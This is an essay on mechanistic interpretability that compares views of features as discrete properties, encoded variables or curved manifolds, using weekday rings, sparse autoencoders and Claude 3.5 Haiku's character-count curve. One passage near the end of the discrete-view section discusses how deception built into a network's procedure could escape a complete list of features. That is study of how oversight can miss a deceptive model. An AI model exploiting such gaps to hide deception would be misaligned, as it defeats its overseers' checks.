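# Features as discrete properties versus features as encoded continuous variables

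## Features, variables and curves in a network's activations

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs. The units that make up a network's internal states are usually called *features*, but the term has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and warned against becoming attached to any of them too early. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that are called features: single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit.

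Researchers have mostly treated a feature as a property that an input has or lacks, such as showing a dog's head. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models place the seven days of the week on a circle, in calendar order. This looks more like one variable with seven values than seven separate properties. Other groups have since reported curves and surfaces for numbers, colours and stars, so researchers now disagree about whether the basic unit is the property, the shape, or the variable whose values the shape represents.

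### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, the list has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers. One can picture an activation as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or as an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point.

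A direction in a network's activations can be represented by a vector φ of length one. The projection φ·*h* measures how far an activation *h* extends along that direction, and it is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of an image model with a direction for dogs' heads. The projection is zero for most photos, positive when there is a dog, and perhaps large when there are many. A discrete feature can therefore vary in strength. It is still discrete because zero means the property is absent and any value above zero means more of that same property.

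The linear representation hypothesis holds that activations are sums of such directions, each standing for one concept:

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each α is the strength of one feature on the present input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, separate a strong version, on which this is the best description of every concept, from a weak one, on which it suits only some. They find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one.

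A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it kept all five, placing them at the corners of a pentagon and using a threshold to filter out most of the interference. Unrelated features can therefore also end up evenly spaced around a ring.

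### Ways of reading and changing an activation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Most pictures that show circles are plots of two or three of these components. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Engels and colleagues usually saw the circles best in the second and third components, because the first represented a kind of intensity.

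Unlike PCA, a probe needs labels. It is a simple model, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict a known value from an activation, such as a city's latitude from the activation at the token for its name. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activation but, as Barez and colleagues insist, not that the network uses it.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features that nobody has named in advance. An SAE turns each activation into a very long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the activation by adding up the matching directions from a dictionary. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and large numbers of nonzero strengths. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah mentions a dictionary of 13 million features, including some for individual San Francisco neighbourhoods. The method assumes that each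 feature is either off or on to some degree along a fixed direction, so an SAE will return discrete features whether or not the network uses them.

Besides reading activations, researchers can intervene on them, changing an activation in the middle of a run to see what happens to the output. Ablation removes a component. For example, researchers can delete the dog's-head component and check whether the caption still mentions a dog. Patching replaces an activation with one copied from another run. Suppose researchers give a model the prompt "Two days from Monday is" and replace the activation at "Monday" with one recorded at "Friday". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the activation at that position encoded the day.

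Steering moves the activation along a path. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Linear steering follows the straight line (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t h*₁ from one activation to another as *t* runs from 0 to 1. Manifold steering follows a fitted curve. From Monday to Thursday, the straight path cuts across the inside of the weekday ring, while the curved path passes Tuesday and Wednesday.

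### Three contrasts

Strictly speaking, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface. Interpretability researchers use the word for almost any bent, low-dimensional arrangement of activations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this usage is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The intrinsic dimension of such a shape is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its ambient dimension is the number of dimensions of the flat space needed to contain it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because one angle locates any point on it, and ambient dimension two, because it needs a plane to contain it. The surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension two and ambient dimension three.

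We can ask whether a feature's values are discrete or continuous, whether they need one dimension or several, and whether they lie on a straight line or a curve. The literature often conflates these three questions, but answering one does not settle the others.

| Example | Values | Ambient dimension | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head in a photo | present or absent, with a strength | 1 | straight |
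| Year of birth along one direction | a range of numbers | 1 | straight |
| Breed of dog, one perpendicular direction per breed | discrete | one per breed | separate points |
| Latitude and longitude on a map | continuous | 2 | flat |
| Day of the week on a ring | seven | 2 | curved |
| Position in the night sky on a sphere | continuous | 3 | curved |

Much of the confusion comes from the word "linear". Olah concedes that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He cares about the second, which requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. A circle can meet this requirement because each point on it defines a ray from the origin, and moving along the ray changes the intensity while moving around the circle changes the meaning.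 Engels and colleagues accept this, and describe their circles as linear because a small flat subspace contains them, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

A continuous variable doesn't have to be encoded along a curve. It can lie along a straight line, like the scale on a thermometer. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) writes that continuous concepts do not fit the binary framework of features that are on or off, but also notes earlier evidence that the values of some of these concepts can be read off linearly.

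### Seven points on a circle

The simplest case that keeps all the difficulties is a regular heptagon. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and give day *k* the vector

*v*ₖ = (cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)).

Monday is then (1, 0), Tuesday about (0.62, 0.78), and so on to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Every vector has length one, and neighbours are 51.4° apart. Engels and colleagues used these seven points as the target for their weekday probe. Real activations are less evenly spaced. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B.

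The seven vectors can be treated as seven properties, each with its own direction, so that a Tuesday activation is one unit of Tuesday and none of anything else. But the directions are far from perpendicular, so a Tuesday activation read along Monday's direction gives 0.62 where it should give zero. A threshold fixes this by subtracting 0.7 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only the Tuesday reading. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues learned the same method.

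One can also describe the days of the week as seven points on a closed curve, the circle formed by (cos θ, sin θ) for every angle θ. Unlike a list of properties, this description shows that Monday is nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday. It also includes points that don't correspond to any day, such as θ = 25.7°, halfway from Monday to Tuesday, but doesn't determine whether these points mean anything.

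One can also describe the vectors as encoding a single variable, the day of the week, which takes exactly one of seven values at a time. The encoding doesn't have to be a circle. Seven perpendicular vectors in seven dimensions would encode the same variable, but their geometry would no longer show which days are neighbours.

All three descriptions fit the seven vectors perfectly, so the vectors alone can't decide between them. The descriptions differ in how they interpret every other point in the plane. For example, the sum of the Monday and Thursday vectors has length 0.45 and points exactly halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. On the property description, it can be read as two days present at once. On the curve description, it is a point well inside the ring, closest to a stretch of the ring where there is no day. On the variable description, it matches no value, because no day is both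 Monday and Thursday.

The property reading also has a problem of its own here, since Tuesday and Wednesday at about a quarter of their strength add up to the very same vector. If strengths may vary, seven properties in two dimensions are recoverable only when at most one of them is on, and that restriction brings the property description very close to the variable. (A real network has thousands of other dimensions in which to keep the cases apart, so this is a fact about the heptagon and not yet about any model.)

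### The curves reported so far

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in the open models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They also found a circle of months in both models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, obtained a circle of months using only counts of which month names occur near each other in Wikipedia text. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century also lie in order along a curve. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work that found numbers on a helix. When a model's task includes placing line breaks in text, it represents the running count of characters along a curve.

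*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an OpenAI text-embedding model arranges colours in the order of the colour wheel. Bhalla and colleagues report that colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie on a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around the bowl. Wurgaft and colleagues find open curves for letters and ages, which do not repeat in a cycle.

The night sky is the most elaborate case. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, prompted seven open models about what lies close to each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects, and fitted the activations to positions on a sphere. In the better models, the fit placed the typical held-out object within 12° to 21° of its true position, roughly the radius of a constellation. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and concluded that the shape is a set of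 spherical harmonics, the wave patterns that a sphere supports, rather than a plain sphere, so even a well-measured shape can be described in more than one way.

### Four views and six questions

On the view that features are discrete properties, a curve is a group of features whose strengths rise and fall in a pattern. For example, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes twelve month features from an SAE with about 131,000 entries and reproduces a month manifold from their strengths alone, ignoring their directions. The selection of features was exploratory, so the result is better evidence that discrete features can reproduce the manifold than that they are the right account of it.

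Others hold that the manifold itself is the feature. Bhalla and colleagues want geometric objects to count as basic units of interpretability alongside directions.

Another position is that the unit of analysis is the encoded variable, and that the curve only carries it. This position needs a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws between a feature as *vehicle*, the pattern inside the network, and a feature as *content*, the condition in the world that the pattern stands for. When a ring in the activations represents the day, the ring is the vehicle and the day is the content.

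Finally, features, variables and curves may all describe the same representation. Olah suggests that a multidimensional feature is something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. If so, the choice between these descriptions is partly a matter of convenience.

Six questions divide the four views, and experiments bear on most of them.

1. Is the curve in the network or in the plot? Researchers usually fit it through a handful of averages, and a smooth line will pass through any seven points.
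2. Is anything encoded between the points? Olah's own test was whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it does, that favours a continuous feature over a set of separate ones.
3. Does later computation use the curve? A network could hold the days in a circle and still work out "two days from Monday" by some route that ignores it.
4. Do the activations encode a quantity? Points can keep their proper order, as house numbers do, without distances between them standing for amounts.
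5. Which variable does a curve encode? The weekday ring might carry the day that the text mentions, the day that the model is about to name, or simply how often day names keep company in print.
6. Can a learned curve work as a variable that the network binds to things? If the meeting is on Monday and the flight on Thursday, the network has to hold two values and keep each with its owner, and on the heptagon the plain sum of the two points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

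## The view that the features are discrete properties

A text can mention Monday or Tuesday, but English has no word for a day a third of the way between them. On the discrete view, the weekday ring is therefore just the arrangement of the directions for seven separate properties. People who take this view can accept every measurement behind the ring, but they deny that the curve through the points is anything in the network. Gupta and colleagues express the same idea in their title, *Spokes, not a Ring*.

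### From neurons to dictionary entries

The idea grew out of work on image models, in which a single neuron sometimes responds to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Elhage and colleagues considered three ways to define such a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, because "cat plus car" would count as a feature alongside cat and car. The second, a concept that humans can understand, is too narrow, because a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described yet. The third, which they had in mind when writing the paper, is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

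The third definition more or less assumes the discrete view. A neuron holds one number, so a feature that can have its own neuron can vary only in strength. A ring needs two numbers, so the weekday could only qualify as several features. Even so, the paper refers readers who think of features as manifolds to an appendix headed "What about Multidimensional Features?" and acknowledges that whether a representation is linear depends on how the features are defined.

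In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes a model that others had trained on random legal games of Othello. A small nonlinear probe could tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white, but a linear probe could not, which looked like a counterexample to the idea that features are directions. Chris Olah argued that the model might be using different features. Nanda then found that it represents a square as "my colour" or "my opponent's colour", which makes sense for a model that plays both sides. A linear probe could read these features, and when Nanda edited the activations along the same directions, the model played moves that were legal on the edited board. Olah made his prediction when the evidence pointed the other way, so its success is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards.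 The result supports directions more than discreteness, though, because the three possible states of a square could just as well be called values of a single variable.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) replaced neurons with the entries of a learned dictionary. They trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and called each entry's direction a feature. They said they were agnostic about whether these features are really what a model is composed of or only a convenient description.

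They had expected discrete features to spread out roughly evenly by pushing each other apart, but found that related features cluster together. Their preferred explanation is that features with similar effects on the output get similar directions. By 2023, the people who had done most to establish the discrete view had also allowed for its main rival. They suggested that features may not have to be one-dimensional, that several correlated features might together form a manifold, and that some manifolds would have no unique description as a finite list of one-dimensional features.

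### Why separate values might lie on a curve

If the units are the points, their arrangement in a ring needs an explanation. The best one starts from how a network processes its own activations. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a threshold or a similar function. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron in the next layer can therefore detect a feature in a single step if the feature has its own direction.

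On the heptagon, a neuron that reads along Monday's direction gets these values:

| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A threshold at 0.8 leaves only Monday, and by symmetry the same threshold isolates any other day along that day's own direction.

If the days lie on a straight line, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6, a threshold at 5.5 isolates Sunday, and a neuron with the opposite sign can isolate Monday. But a threshold at 2.5 lets through Friday, Saturday and Sunday along with Thursday, and no other single threshold does better for Thursday. To isolate it, the network would need at least two neurons and a further step to combine their outputs. In general, one threshold divides the space with a flat boundary, which can separate a single point from the others only if that point lies outside the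 smallest convex region containing them. Every point on a circle meets this condition, but only the two end points on a line do.

A curve may therefore exist to keep separate values separately readable, and in that case its shape is not evidence that anything lies between them. The arrangement needs only two dimensions however many values there are, but the values become harder to tell apart as their number grows. The gap between the right reading and the next highest is 0.38 with seven values, 0.13 with twelve months, and only 0.02 with the 31 days of a month. A little noise would hide a gap that small.

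The argument has two weaknesses. First, it assumes a fixed activation strength. A Tuesday activation at 1.3 times the normal strength gives 0.81 along Monday's direction and sets off the Monday neuron, so a real network would have to compare readings or keep the strengths under control. Second, it doesn't explain the order of the days. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 equally readable orders, yet the models use calendar order. Bricken and colleagues' explanation for clumping would help if neighbouring days have similar effects on the next word. But the discrete view then relies on relations among the seven properties, which the other views take as their starting point.

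### How a sparse autoencoder divides up a curve

Most of the discrete features that researchers study come from SAEs, so it matters what an SAE does when it meets a curve. Bhalla and colleagues begin with a generalisation of the linear representation hypothesis that they call an additive mixture of manifolds. An activation *x* is a sum

*x* = *f*₁(*m*₁) + *f*₂(*m*₂) + *f*₃(*m*₃) + …

in which each *m* is a point on one manifold, each *f* places that manifold in the activation space, and only a few of the possible terms are present for any one input. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the familiar sum of directions with strengths. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks have this form. They use it because it lets them say exactly what recovering a manifold would mean.

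In the best case, which they call subspace capture, a small fixed group of dictionary entries rebuilds every point on the manifold, and the group has no more entries than the manifold has ambient dimensions. The same entries stay active all the way round and only their strengths change, like the two coordinates of a point moving around a circle. A theorem gives conditions for this:

- the manifold lies in a flat subspace of *k* dimensions, and some *k* entries of the dictionary span exactly that subspace;
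- no two entries in the dictionary have a similarity above μ, where μ is less than 1/(2*k* − 1);
- the SAE's reconstruction error is no more than a small number λ.

An idealised decoder that finds the sparsest combination will then capture the manifold with an error of order λ. For a circle, *k* is 2, so μ must be below 1/3, which puts any two entries at least 70° apart. A dictionary with one entry per weekday fails that condition because neighbouring days on the heptagon have a similarity of 0.62. A trained SAE is also further from the ideal than the theorem suggests, because its strengths can't be negative and so two entries aren't enough to cover a whole circle.

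The alternative to capture is tiling, in which each entry responds on only one stretch of the manifold. In one of Anthropic's Claude models, ten entries tile the character count. Neuroscientists call this use of overlapping detectors coarse coding. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, different stretches use almost entirely different entries, such as one for Monday and another for Tuesday. In dilution, the active groups overlap heavily, many entries are redundant, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

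They tested this on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, which they mixed in 128 dimensions and gave to SAEs with 512 entries. An SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four entries per input. With fewer, it split the shapes among unrelated groups of entries, and with many more, it diluted them.

For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five kinds of SAE on the activations at layer 19, allowing 64, 128 or 256 active entries per input. Averaged over manifolds and kinds of SAE, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the manifold's ambient dimension. In this dilution, the geometry is preserved but spread over many partly redundant entries, so nobody would notice it by inspecting them one at a time.

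Some details fit the discrete view fairly well. Individual entries responded to particular days. On the curve of years, most of the SAEs had entries for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. An entry for years ending in 7 covers 1917, 1927 and 1937 but not the years between, so it isn't a tile in the ordinary sense. It looks more like a property that many separate years share, which a single smooth curve of years would not show. However, one could also call the last digit a second variable with ten values.

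Other details fit this view less well. The boundary between one day's region and the next depended on the kind of SAE. Some kinds divided the surrounding space by angle, and others divided it with straight boundaries.

### More entries, narrower tiles

The number of tiles also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. As the dictionary grew from 4 entries to 8 and then 24, the SAE covered the circle with narrower tiles, and the total loss fell slightly each time. The circle itself stayed the same, so the number of tiles does not measure how many values it carried.

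In a large dictionary, every extra tile uses up an entry that could have gone to something else. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of sharing out *N* entries so as to minimise

Σ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), where Σ *n*ᵢ = *N*.

Here *p*ᵢ is how often feature *i* occurs, *n*ᵢ is the number of entries it gets, and *L*ᵢ is the loss that remains. A simple discrete feature needs only one entry, and a second doesn't reduce the loss. If all features are like that, an SAE with *N* entries finds the *N* most common ones, and a larger dictionary finds more features.

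An SAE can keep using more dictionary entries on a single manifold. Suppose that frequency falls with a feature's rank *i* as *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−β, where *n* is the number of entries used on it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the dictionary size *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to greatly reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

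Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, and their own experiments give a reason to doubt it. Every point on their circle was the same distance from the centre. When they let the distance vary, as it does in real activations, extra entries stopped helping at about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A circle would then get four entries, none of which would represent a particular day.

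They also checked whether neighbouring entries point in almost the same direction, as they should under heavy tiling. They found little of this crowding in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In one of these SAEs, only a few entries had a near-duplicate, and none of those duplicates was ever active across more than 250 million tokens.

The compass-point finding, taken together with the Llama results, gives the discrete view modest support. If an SAE trained on a full circle of varying strength learns compass points, then entries that respond to single days suggest that the Llama SAE was trained on something more like seven separate rays. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the toy SAEs had to represent only one shape, while the Llama SAEs had to represent a whole language.

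### Whether the tiles belong to the tool

The main objection to the discrete view is that the tiles may be products of the SAE rather than parts of the network if they get narrower as the dictionary grows, and change with the sparsity setting and the kind of SAE. Bhalla and colleagues use the same point to defend SAEs against the criticism that they return different features on different training runs. A curve has many equally good tilings, so two runs can produce different ones without either being wrong. That is a fair defence of the SAE, but it is a problem for the view that the tiles are the network's own units.

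Bricken and colleagues had already found a version of the problem, which they call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three for it, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would return, and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set more coarsely.

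The three base64 entries show why this is plausible. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third, which puzzled Bricken and colleagues at first, responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. These are real differences in the data, and the SAE's training did not specify them. However, an SAE could keep splitting a continuous curve indefinitely, and Bricken and colleagues themselves suggest that manifolds might be the reason the splitting continued. At the extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every activation in its training data would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

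Some evidence also suggests that the entries are more than artefacts. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and matched each entry in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second. The median correlation between their activations was 0.72, against 0.46 for the same comparison between neurons. But the two models had the same architecture and training data, and a tool that imposes a pattern would impose it on both. Bricken and colleagues make the more cautious claim that if the method contributes to the result, it does so consistently.

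A stronger reply is that SAEs can find discrete features without anyone knowing the variable in advance. To plot the weekday ring with PCA, a researcher first has to think of weekdays and collect the seven names. Engels and colleagues instead found their circles in GPT-2 small by clustering the entries of existing SAE dictionaries.

Bhalla and colleagues extend this with a method that groups entries by when they are active rather than by where they point. They fit an Ising model, a tool from physics for systems of interacting on-off units. The model gives each pair of entries a number for how much one being active favours or discourages the other, after accounting for the rest of the dictionary. The number is positive for entries that jointly span a manifold and negative for entries that tile it, so strong numbers of either sign mark a group. The method recovered known manifolds for temperature,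 colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

It is unclear how much of a model consists of such groups. In a comment under *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who had examined about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B reported that only the days and the months looked clearly interesting. If curves are that rare, the discrete view describes nearly all features and the ring is an exception. But the researcher acknowledged that the method may have missed some, and Bhalla and colleagues give a reason to think so. In their test on colours, days and temperature, grouping entries by the similarity of their directions did not produce the right groups, while using the Ising model did.

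The reply from discovery is a good argument for using SAEs. It is a weaker argument about what the units are, because in all these cases the result worth reporting was the group of entries. The separate entries led researchers to the ring, but that doesn't mean the network computes with them.

A broader criticism comes from within SAE research. Finding many properties that have their own directions supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, but researchers can easily go on to assume the strong version. A model that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six features, but a large enough dictionary may use nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, because it can then represent a red triangle with one active entry instead of two. The longer dictionary explains less about how the model works. Discrete features also don't have to be properties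 of the input. A model might count how often it has repeated some internal step, and a researcher who labels features by reading the texts that activate them would struggle to recognise the counter.

The most far-reaching part of this criticism is that knowledge can be implicit in how a system works without being represented anywhere in it. A chess program may choose a move because a long search favoured it, yet have no component that represents the reason. This counts against manifolds and encoded variables as much as against discrete properties, but it especially undermines the hope that made discrete features attractive. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a network so that they could say it would never, for instance, deliberately deceive. They hoped to show that "deceptive behavior" features play no part in certain circuits, rather than that the network has no such features,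 since a network must represent deception to model the world. If the deception were in the network's procedure and had no feature of its own, even a complete list of features would not reveal it.

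## The view that the manifold is the feature

The facts about tiling also support the opposite conclusion, because an SAE can cover the same circle with four entries or with twenty-four. On this view, the circle is the feature, and the entries are only a way of describing it. The best evidence comes from the number of characters so far in a line of text, a variable that few people would think of as a concept.

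### From a toy circle to a definition

The question goes back to image models. Researchers who looked inside InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, found about ten curve-detecting neurons that each respond to a different range of orientations. Since a curve can have any orientation, a network could instead encode the angle in one neuron, or its sine and cosine in two. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked why a network would use about ten.

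They used the same kind of small network that had produced the pentagon of five features, but gave it a large number of features spaced evenly around a circle. For each data point they picked a random angle θ and a strength *m*. A feature at angle φ then took the value

*m* cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

if φ was close enough to θ, and zero otherwise. The length scale ℓ controls how precisely the network has to locate a point on the circle. They found that the network could break the circle up into discrete pieces, although the data contained no boundaries. They called this "emergent discretization" and wondered whether it might be what researchers mean by a feature. The results were very preliminary, and they suspected that the pieces at the smallest length scale were a failure of training. Still, the suggestion reverses the usual order of explanation. The manifold comes first, and discrete features are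 what a network makes of it.

In July 2024 Olah, again writing for Anthropic, worked out what a manifold would have to look like if features combine by addition and scaling a feature changes only its intensity. The simplest way for a manifold to combine with other features by addition is to be nearly perpendicular to all of them. Earlier results with probes and steering still hold if the manifold is treated as the feature, because any one fixed meaning, such as Tuesday, still has its own direction.

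Olah also suspected that manifolds would bend more than their basic shape requires. The vectors for neighbouring points are almost parallel, but the network may need to distinguish them, so it might bend the manifold through extra dimensions. A manifold that looks like a simple circle in the first two principal components might then also curve through later ones, and a researcher who discarded those as noise would lose part of the geometry.

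A definition must also specify when a shape with several dimensions is one feature and when it is several. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet either of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*), as latitude and longitude might be. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, in one of which *b* is always zero, as with breeds of dog that each have their own direction. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible and counts as one feature. Real data rarely meets the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how nearly it does. On both scores, the weekday cluster in GPT-2 small was harder to split than typical clusters. However, the strict definition suits a continuous curve better than seven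 points. If the weekdays form an exact heptagon and *b* is the distance from the line through Monday and Tuesday, then *b* is zero only on those two days, so the heptagon is a mixture if the definition is read literally.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width, so a language model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. This is hard because the model receives tokens, which aren't labelled with their length in characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

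In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so the model should break the line. A shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted. This decision requires the number of characters so far, the width of the line, the difference between the two, and the length of a word the model has not yet produced.

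For a larger test, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model adapted to every width, placing breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

A probe can predict the character count from a weighted sum of the numbers in an early layer's activation. Its R² is 0.985, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. This shows only that the count rises steadily along some direction, not that it lies on a straight line. It could lie on a curve like a spiral staircase, where height alone shows how far someone has climbed.

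Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. They needed six components to capture 95% of the variance. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one but an ambient dimension of about six.

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve using a dictionary of 10 million entries, which they trained with a method related to the SAE. Ten of these entries respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two of the ten are active at once. With only these ten entries, the researchers could rebuild the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near the entries.

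The discrete view fits this case less well than it fits weekdays. With 150 values and ten entries, no value has its own entry. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters, which suggests that the model doesn't represent neighbouring counts as separate properties. Reading a count from the entries requires knowing how far the activation lies between one entry and the next, which is its position on the curve.

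They also tested whether the model uses this six-dimensional space. Deleting the leading components at one early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. At the end of the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for some other count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they confined the edit to the six dimensions. But both tests are about the space that contains the curve, and they would have given the same results if the 150 averages had formed some other shape in it.

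### Heads that build and turn the curve

The argument that the curve itself is the feature is based on how the model uses it. Attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, perform most of this computation. A head computes a vector called a query from the current token and a vector called a key from each earlier token. The larger the inner product of the query and a key, the more the head copies from that earlier token.

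Heads in the first layer start to build the curve. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the previous line break, and after that it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Since a token has about four characters on average, this gives a rough estimate of the count, which the head adjusts if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the heads shift their attention at different distances from the line break, so their outputs add up to a curve. The five most important heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

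At each line break, the model represents the width of the finished line on a second curve of the same kind. To detect that the current line is nearly full, it has to compare points on the two curves. Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions for a count and for the equal width initially have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means identical directions. Heads they call boundary heads apply a linear map that aligns the curves and raises the similarity to almost 1. Each count then matches a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

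A single boundary head isn't precise enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model therefore uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, so that where one head's output changes slowly, another's changes quickly. Their outputs sum to a curve in two dimensions along which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted or replaced this part of the activation, they again changed the model's line breaks.

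In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The sums of one vector from each subspace form a grid of points, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues set this boundary using averages and then tested it on real text, where it had an AUC of 0.91. This means that a random place where the line should break scored higher than a random place where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

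They also used their account to construct what they call a visual illusion. In files that record changes to code, the string "@@" marks a point where a count may need to restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example drew these heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. They tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or delimiters. This is good evidence for their account of the heads, but it would support a description in terms of discrete entries equally well.

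### Why one dimension is not enough

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a network shouldn't put a count on a straight line. One is that it makes comparison difficult. If the count *i* and the width *k* are both positions on a line, their inner product is *i* times *k*, which grows whenever either of them does, so no threshold on the product can separate the cases where *i* and *k* are close together from the rest.

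On a unit circle, the inner product of two points at angles α and β is cos(α − β), which depends only on the difference between the angles and is largest when they match. The head can move this peak to any other difference by rotating one circle by a fixed angle. Its weights can perform this rotation because rotation is linear. In one dimension, a linear operation can only scale or flip the line.

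The other reason is resolution. To distinguish 41 from 42 despite noise, the network needs some minimum distance between the two points. On a line, 150 steps of that size would make the activation for the last count far longer than that for the first, which causes problems for the network. Most networks also rescale their activations between layers, which removes much of the difference in length, and points far out along a line all have nearly the same direction. A curve that winds around the origin at a roughly constant distance can keep its points apart without making any activation longer.

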